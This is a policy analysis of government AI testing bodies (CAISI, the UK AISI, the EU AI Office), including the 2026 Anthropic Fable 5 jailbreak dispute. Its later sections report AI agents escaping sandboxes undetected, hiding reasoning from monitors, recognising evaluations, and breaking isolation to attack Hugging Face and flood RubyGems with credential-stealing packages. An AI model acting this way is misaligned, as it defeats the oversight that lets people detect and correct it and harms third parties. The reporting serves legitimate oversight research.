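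The centre has mostly stopped publishing judgements of particular American models. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, after the reported pause. The centre also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April. If the administration now allows reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, it may have a security reason, since Chinese open-weight models are already available to everyone. Foreign governments and companies could still easily dismiss the reports as trade promotion.

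### Budget and directors

CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2026 it could also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns to it.

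OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request could be public-spirited, but a developer also benefits from a competent, friendly government office that finds flaws at public expense and cannot punish anyone. More money would help the centre only if the centre also became free to report findings that OpenAI dislikes.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since led the centre temporarily alongside that job. A part-time acting director has less time to build relationships with developers, and less standing to argue with the White House, than a full-time, permanent one.

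### Independence or influence

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decision-making. In November, two former government officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, with informal reporting lines.

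Critics fear that the White House could change or soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Supporters think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. The centre's recent history gives some support to both views.

The argument for moving the centre closer to decision makers is that it had little influence where it was. In June its staff seem to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government restricted it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision, which several of the president's advisers and business leaders had fought over. Kratsios and Cairncross are among the officials the NSA director must consult about covered frontier models. Someone who reports to them could show test results to the people making a decision that a scientist in a Commerce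 Department laboratory may not know is under discussion.

The case against White House involvement is that it has already coincided with less openness. Reuters relayed a report that in about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre. The pause in public reports followed in June, and the centre's permanent director left in July. The timing does not prove that either man caused these changes, but it suggests that a closer relationship with the White House does not automatically bring the centre more authority. The centre's $10 million appropriation had not increased by November.

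### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The three tests that Cash and colleagues proposed give different results for different audiences. Inside the government, the centre's technical credibility is high. Transformer reported that many people consider its staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research on OpenAI's language models. Outsiders have less evidence to judge by. They can criticise the draft guidance on uplift, but they cannot check how the centre applied its methods to an unreleased model or whether a company disputed the result.

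Pre-deployment testing produces findings early enough to be relevant, but the centre has no power over release, and a developer can ignore its advice. Its findings seem most likely to matter when they have an obvious user. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems before the government buys them. A purchasing official choosing between two models can use the test results directly. The move to the White House might create a similar user for results about dangerous capabilities, if the president's staff want them.

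Legitimacy is the centre's weakest point. Its official functions include assessing the security risks of American AI and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. One office can do both honestly, but a European regulator who receives a favourable report on an American model has reason to wonder whether the second function influenced it. Smaller developers also complain that only their larger rivals saw the framework's rules. Both problems would probably get worse if the centre reported to political appointees in the White House.

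The move therefore gives up some legitimacy to gain some salience. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how officials treat unwelcome findings. If the centre told the White House that a popular American model was unsafe, close access would help only if officials were willing to listen. A record kept outside the White House would make the finding harder to suppress. For example, the centre could send each evaluation of a covered model to the congressional committees that oversee the centre, with the classified parts separate. Guston's account of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests why this might work, since members of both parties would then have a reason to protect the centre's neutrality.

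Congress has considered changing the centre's legal position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June, would write the centre's current work into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and put the centre in charge of licensing independent auditors. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with safety. Energy has more expertise in nuclear weapons, while a move to Defense would put civilian testing closer to the NSA's secrecy.

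Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit. To prevent another director from leaving after four days, or another instruction to stop publishing, the statute would also have to set a fixed term for the director and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation by a deadline.

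## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut them down for everyone. CAISI, the department's testing centre, seems to have examined one of them days earlier. Officials had apparently known the release date, and Anthropic had already heard from Amazon about the flaw that alarmed officials. Most of the relevant facts had therefore reached someone on each side before the shutdown, but nobody was responsible for putting them together.

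Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that find and fix software vulnerabilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

### Distrust before the release

Relations were already bad, because Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

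A dispute over who could use an earlier version of Mythos made things worse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get the model, and officials approved the list. *The Washington Post* reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. In Gizmodo's account, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, the additional organisations already had access when officials heard about them. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

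The *Post* also reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the paper. If the report is right, Amazon's warning reached officials who were already looking for a reason to act.

### 9 to 11 June: how Amazon's warning reached the Treasury

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that it had told the government the date several times without hearing an objection. US and British government testers had also probed Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had stated publicly that people would probably find ways around some of the safeguards.

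A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on early review of advanced models, which gave officials a new reason to pay attention. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports, citing several unnamed sources, that the government had told Anthropic the release would be the order's first test case. But the agencies had until August to write the review process, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow in June.

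Within about two days, Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's warning to the government was close to accidental. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else on Thursday 11 June. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the flaw, and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and also told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's most advanced models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called various senior officials that evening and the next morning.

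Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more. With that much to lose, it had little reason to exaggerate a flaw, which made the warning more credible. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments and may have worried about seeming to hide a danger from its customers. Its only public comment was that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

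### 12 June: a deadline of 90 minutes

The two sides spoke on Friday but give different accounts of the timing and content of their discussions. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that on a 1 p.m. call, Washington time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

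The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law treats giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

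Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence. The Commerce Department has sent many of these to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and accounts from reporters who later saw copies largely support this. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. But News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. On the evening of the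 letter, Anthropic was still writing that it had reviewed a report it "believed" was the reason for the order.

Anthropic may have been addressing the wrong concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. If that suspicion did influence the decision, improving Fable 5's safeguards could not have resolved it.

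### The two accounts

Most of the claims on both sides come from people who would not give their names.

| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order (unnamed officials) | The government explicitly approved the release (the company, without a named speaker) |
| Reaching Amodei on 12 June | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (unnamed official) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes (unnamed source) |
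| The request to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (David Sacks, by name) | The company never refused, and officials gave it no details (unnamed source) |
| The seriousness of the flaw | A bypass that opens up a cyberweapon is serious (Sacks, by name) | The findings were minor, and other public models could match them (company statement) |

The claims about approval appear in Axios' *They screwed us*, whose title quotes an official. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the government "did not object". The people involved may have understood approval differently, since a company can easily leave a meeting believing it has consent when officials thought they were only being notified. Neither side has published a document showing whether officials consented.

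Sacks gave the fullest on-the-record account, but it was second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He also wrote that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the order. But an official quoted by Axios said colleagues had long called Anthropic a "bad actor", so the disputes probably affected how officials heard the company's first answer.

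Anthropic has the better evidence on the flaw itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with that report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic chose the tests and showed Moussouris the report, but anyone with the report could repeat the comparison, and the administration has not published a rebuttal.

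Anthropic was describing what the bypass had produced so far, whereas officials seem to have worried about what a better bypass could release from a more powerful model. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Evidence that weaker models could produce the same results does not address that worry.

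### 26 June: partial restoration

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible at present.

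The talks improved after Anthropic changed who spoke for it. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the chief compute officer, met Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to unnamed people quoted in Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

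The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. It suggests that an agreed list of Mythos users, with a rule for adding names, could have avoided some of the earlier trouble.

### 30 June: controls lifted

Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. The company had trained a new classifier, which it says stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

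Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI, whose public reports were on hold, has not published the results. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the department's experts thought highly of safeguards that Lutnick had judged inadequate. Both judgements could be reasonable, because strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a minister will not accept. Outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick had CAISI's view before he signed the first letter.

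Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, did little to clear this up when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, and said no such review was required.

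In the 30 June letter Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm note Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but set no criteria for doing so and offered the company no notice, hearing or appeal.

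Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company promised to give designated government partners early access to significant new models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the testers. It also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for joint research. But it did not specify whom it would notify about jailbreaks or set a deadline, so that promise would not have prevented the confusion of 12 June.

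Anthropic's proposal for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, may prove more useful. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave attackers abilities that existing tools do not, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first measure. Officials could have disputed that score, but they and Anthropic would have been arguing about the same question.

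### What a working liaison could have changed

A liaison would have helped most by compiling a single technical record. Amazon's report, Anthropic's comparison with other models and CAISI's test results were in different places, and Anthropic had to guess which document had caused the order. Anthropic had checked the findings against other models by Friday evening, so government testers with the same report could probably have done so over a weekend. The record would also have needed the evidence about Chinese access, which only someone with a security clearance could have compared with Anthropic's user list.

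Both sides also lacked a contact who could make decisions. Anthropic had been dealing with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the national-security agencies, and a warning that started with Bessent ended in an order from Lutnick. The argument over whether Amodei was reachable shows the danger of relying on a chief executive. If Anthropic had kept a named deputy with authority to restrict a model on call at all hours, officials would not have needed to reach him.

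A response time agreed in advance would have helped if paired with a temporary measure. Fable 5 already passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have agreed to send all cybersecurity requests there for 48 hours while both sides examined the report. Security professionals would have lost a useful tool for two days, but hundreds of millions of other users would have kept access to the model. This would have addressed a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but not a suspicion that a foreign group was using Mythos.

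Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and the way the warning was passed on may make Amazon hesitate to report another flaw in a partner's product. A liaison could have received the report and checked it before any minister acted.

### What a liaison could not have changed

Officials who see a company as an opponent may distrust whoever vouches for it. Axios reported that after the shutdown, the administration dismissed a cybersecurity expert enlisted by Anthropic, calling the expert a "radical Democrat". A reviewer chosen jointly beforehand would have been harder to dismiss. Replacing Amodei with Brown eased the talks but did not remove the government's demands, and Anthropic still had to change its product to get Fable 5 back.

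Pressure also led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards and offer the government more access than before, which ordinary talks had not achieved. An official could fairly conclude that the order worked. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. A liaison can make such threats less frequent by settling problems early, but cannot eliminate them.

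A liaison could not have supplied the missing legal procedure either. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June when his department had first raised its concern, through which channel, and whether it had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. The department had no published procedure that required these steps before it stopped a released model. Export lawyers also doubted that the law covers models that people use remotely without receiving a copy. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

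Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by statute. Such a law would have to specify what evidence an agency needs, how long a company has to reply, and who hears an appeal. A liaison could help both sides meet the deadlines. The only formal limits on the June 2026 order were those Lutnick chose to set in his next letter.

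## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

Anthropic let British and American officials test Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. The British testers work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal right to see any company's model. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from frontier developers, examine their models and fine them. AISI and the AI Office deal with largely the same companies, which allows a rough comparison of what governments learn through voluntary and compulsory access.

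### A research institute inside a ministry

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems.

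Bloomberg has described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The money has helped it recruit from the companies it tests. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had done research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Civil service rules require staff to declare conflicts of interest and can restrict the jobs they take after leaving. The government wrote those rules for civil servants in general, few of whom assess the products of a firm they have just left or might soon join.

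AISI cannot block a release and has not asked for that power. In October 2026 it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It wants to work out good practice with industry and others, which could later inform formal standards. It is just as cautious with ministers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that the institute's trends report does not aim to make policy recommendations. Pielke's honest broker would at least lay out the policy options. Companies have little reason to fight an office that makes no policy recommendations, but ministers can also ignore it more easily.

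### Attacking the safeguards

Much of AISI's work for companies involves attacking their safeguards. It tests models before and after release, and developers use the findings to strengthen their protections, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, but they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

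Developers have good reason to welcome this work, since a flaw that AISI reports privately does them less harm than one that a customer discovers. Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers is the best-documented result. But the tests miss some flaws, such as the way past Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon found.

### The December 2026 tests of monitoring

AISI's latest findings are less welcome because no company can patch the problems they describe. They concern monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A common way to supervise an AI agent is to have a second model read the agent's actions and written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong.

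In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, warned that this kind of supervision could get harder. It drew on 25 interviews with experts in frontier companies, government, charities and universities. AISI then tracked the problem in its pre-deployment tests and published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

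The Chinese news site ifeng.com summarised three of the experiments. In the first, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

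In the second, researchers told models to leave a particular subject out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In the third, researchers had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

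AISI ran this experiment on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards switched off, and could not have run it properly on the product customers use. Companies give very few outsiders that kind of access, and that access is the strongest argument for AISI's friendly approach.

The report also hints at a drawback of this arrangement. AISI named Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but it identified the newest model it tested only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose the developer. DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. A code name lets AISI publish a result that it might otherwise have to withhold, and the trend matters more to policymakers than the name. But customers who don't know which model DERWENT is cannot avoid it or question its developer. The government signed general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are statements of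 intent with no legal force, and outsiders cannot tell from them how much say a company has over what AISI writes about it.

Early access may also become less informative. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in 96% of cases that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. If so, even testers with full access would need evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, which only the companies hold.

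### An accident in AISI's own tests

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. Testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* describes the changes AISI made in the meantime, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them.

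Developers give AISI access to models without safeguards, so they depend on its security as much as it depends on their goodwill. The accident gave them reason to doubt that security. AISI was right to publish an account of the accident, and doing so probably helped, because it can more persuasively ask companies to disclose their accidents if it has disclosed its own.

### Washington asks for the first look

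AISI lost access to some American models that September. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and did not give it to AISI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

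According to Politico, the request came from the office of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who negotiated with Anthropic in June. A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

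The US government has a sensible argument for going first. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have repaired them, and the government wants its own networks repaired early. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and a delay in Washington leaves their defenders less time. The US and British governments also have ways to share secrets, which they would use for the cryptographic findings in December.

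The companies were not in a strong position to refuse. As written, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had also covered British government testers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in the same month Cairncross's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Stan wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the September request so far.

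The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access without going against the White House, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the reasons are unclear. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its November release, which suggests that access did resume. But as far as outsiders know, nothing stops the White House from making the same request about the next model.

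### Whether goodwill is enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, argued in 2024 that voluntary access left AISI too dependent on the companies it tested. It wanted AISI to have legal powers to obtain the information it needs and to delay the release of an unsafe model. Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that companies share more with testers they trust than with inspectors they fear. A law can compel a company to provide access, but the company's engineers decide how much time to spend explaining what they provide.

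The events of 2026 partly support both arguments. AISI has had access to models before release and without safeguards, and has spoken to experts inside the companies. A court order probably could not have produced all of this in time to be useful. But the defenders of trust mostly considered the risk that a company would lose patience with AISI. In September a third party interrupted AISI's work with Anthropic, and the good relations between the two did not help. A British law might not have helped much either, because an American company caught between two governments would probably give in to the one that can shut its products down.

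AISI's reputation for seeking only knowledge could also erode. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that after the American reversal, the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and call for international regulation. If AISI's test results become the evidence for binding rules, developers will treat its researchers more like regulators, even if the researchers don't see themselves that way.

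### The AI Office's legal powers

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which broadly means frontier models. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, a case can go through these steps:

1. The AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which is an informal stage before any demand.
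2. The Commission can require the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline.
3. If the answers are inadequate, or the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
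4. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The offences include giving misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation.

The EU's fine for misleading answers is a penalty for lying, which in Kartik's model allows companies to communicate more information. AISI has no similar penalty, so a company that gave it false information would risk only damaging their relationship.

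Most developers deal with the Office through a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025 and which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused when it came out. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to give the Office unredacted copies of their safety framework and of a risk report on each model, while the public may get only a summary. In return, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and that they can expect "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more questions.

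The Office's weak point is timing, because a signatory's risk report on a model is due when the model goes on sale in Europe, and the Act gives the Office no routine right to test the model before that. By then, AISI's testers may already have spent weeks testing it.

### A panel that can raise its own alarm

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. The Commission selects up to 60 members through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of all companies that supply AI systems or models, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests. SAGE's participants did not have to declare their interests publicly until the pandemic was well under way.

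The panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. This power is an improvement on JASON and SAGE, which mostly had to wait for someone to ask. The Commission may investigate in response, but it does not have to.

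A strict independence rule excludes many of the field's leading experts because they work for developers. The panel's members, mostly academics, could suspect a danger but lack the information to confirm it. The Act partly addresses this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf. But the Commission is also the body the panel is supposed to alert, and an official there who would rather not know can delay acting on the request.

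### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

The Act requires frontier developers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. This is the clearest public example of a frontier developer giving information to the Office, but the Office does not have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders may not hear of them.

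It is debatable whether OpenAI had to report at all. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its drafters wrote this definition with finished products in mind and did not change it when they later added the rules for general-purpose models. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nobody damaged a physical object. The Commission's guidelines and the code both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code sets a five-day deadline for a first report, but neither binds a court.

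The model mainly responsible for the attack was also an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. LawAI argues that the duty still applied because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident, also took part. OpenAI would have had a better excuse for silence if only the internal model had been involved.

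OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the uncertain scope of the duty may partly explain this. A company may also find it easier to report an incident that will become public anyway, and the Hugging Face attack was hard to hide.

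### What the law adds and what it may cost

| | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | The developer's consent | The AI Act, with a voluntary code |
| What it usually receives | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Documents and incident reports |
| When | Before and after release | Around release, and after an incident |
| If a company misleads it | The relationship suffers | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
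| Power over a risky model | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Who can cut off access | The developer, or a government that leans on it | The developer, by leaving the EU market or by defying the law |

The law mainly adds a minimum level of cooperation, because the Office can require answers from a developer that dislikes it, even one that has signed no agreement. The White House would find it much harder to ask a company to break European law than to skip a voluntary test in London. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential incident information with regulators in other countries, so American officials could learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company.

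A legal reporting duty may make companies less candid, though the effect is hard to measure. Company lawyers have to decide whether an event falls under the duty, and an engineer who would have mentioned something odd to a friendly tester may be told to wait for their answer. The RubyGems incident is consistent with this, but the companies might have kept quiet about such incidents without any law, and nobody has published a list of what AISI hears informally that the Office does not.

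LawAI proposes rewarding companies for reporting, as the FAA does for pilots. The Commission could state that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will monitor them instead of punishing them. That seems worth trying, particularly since, under the code, a report is already not an admission of wrongdoing. The FAA's scheme works partly because the agency can often learn about a pilot's mistake from radar. The Office has no similar way to detect incidents, so a developer that doesn't report one is less likely to be caught than a pilot is.

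A broader reporting duty would also have to require developers to look for risks and incidents. LawAI makes this point about California's law, under which large developers submit summaries of their own assessments of the risks from models they use internally. A company can limit what the state learns by assessing less. LawAI recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also recommends defining reportable events by what anyone could observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. Engineers could apply such a definition without legal advice.

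## Officials with ties to AI companies

Britain's AI Security Institute hires researchers from the companies it tests, while the EU's scientific panel accepts only people who are independent of them. The US Commerce Department switched from the first approach to the second. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, its centre for testing AI models, but he was out of the job four days later.

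### Why Burns lost the job

Accounts differ on whether Burns ever properly held the post. Mitchell reported the Commerce Department's account that he was still completing the steps to join when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Hansen cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Unnamed officials also complained that nobody had told them about the appointment, according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

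These versions are compatible, since a new director can start work before the paperwork is finished, but the department's account leaves out the reason. Burns's LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, so the Commerce Department presumably knew about the connection and the White House did not.

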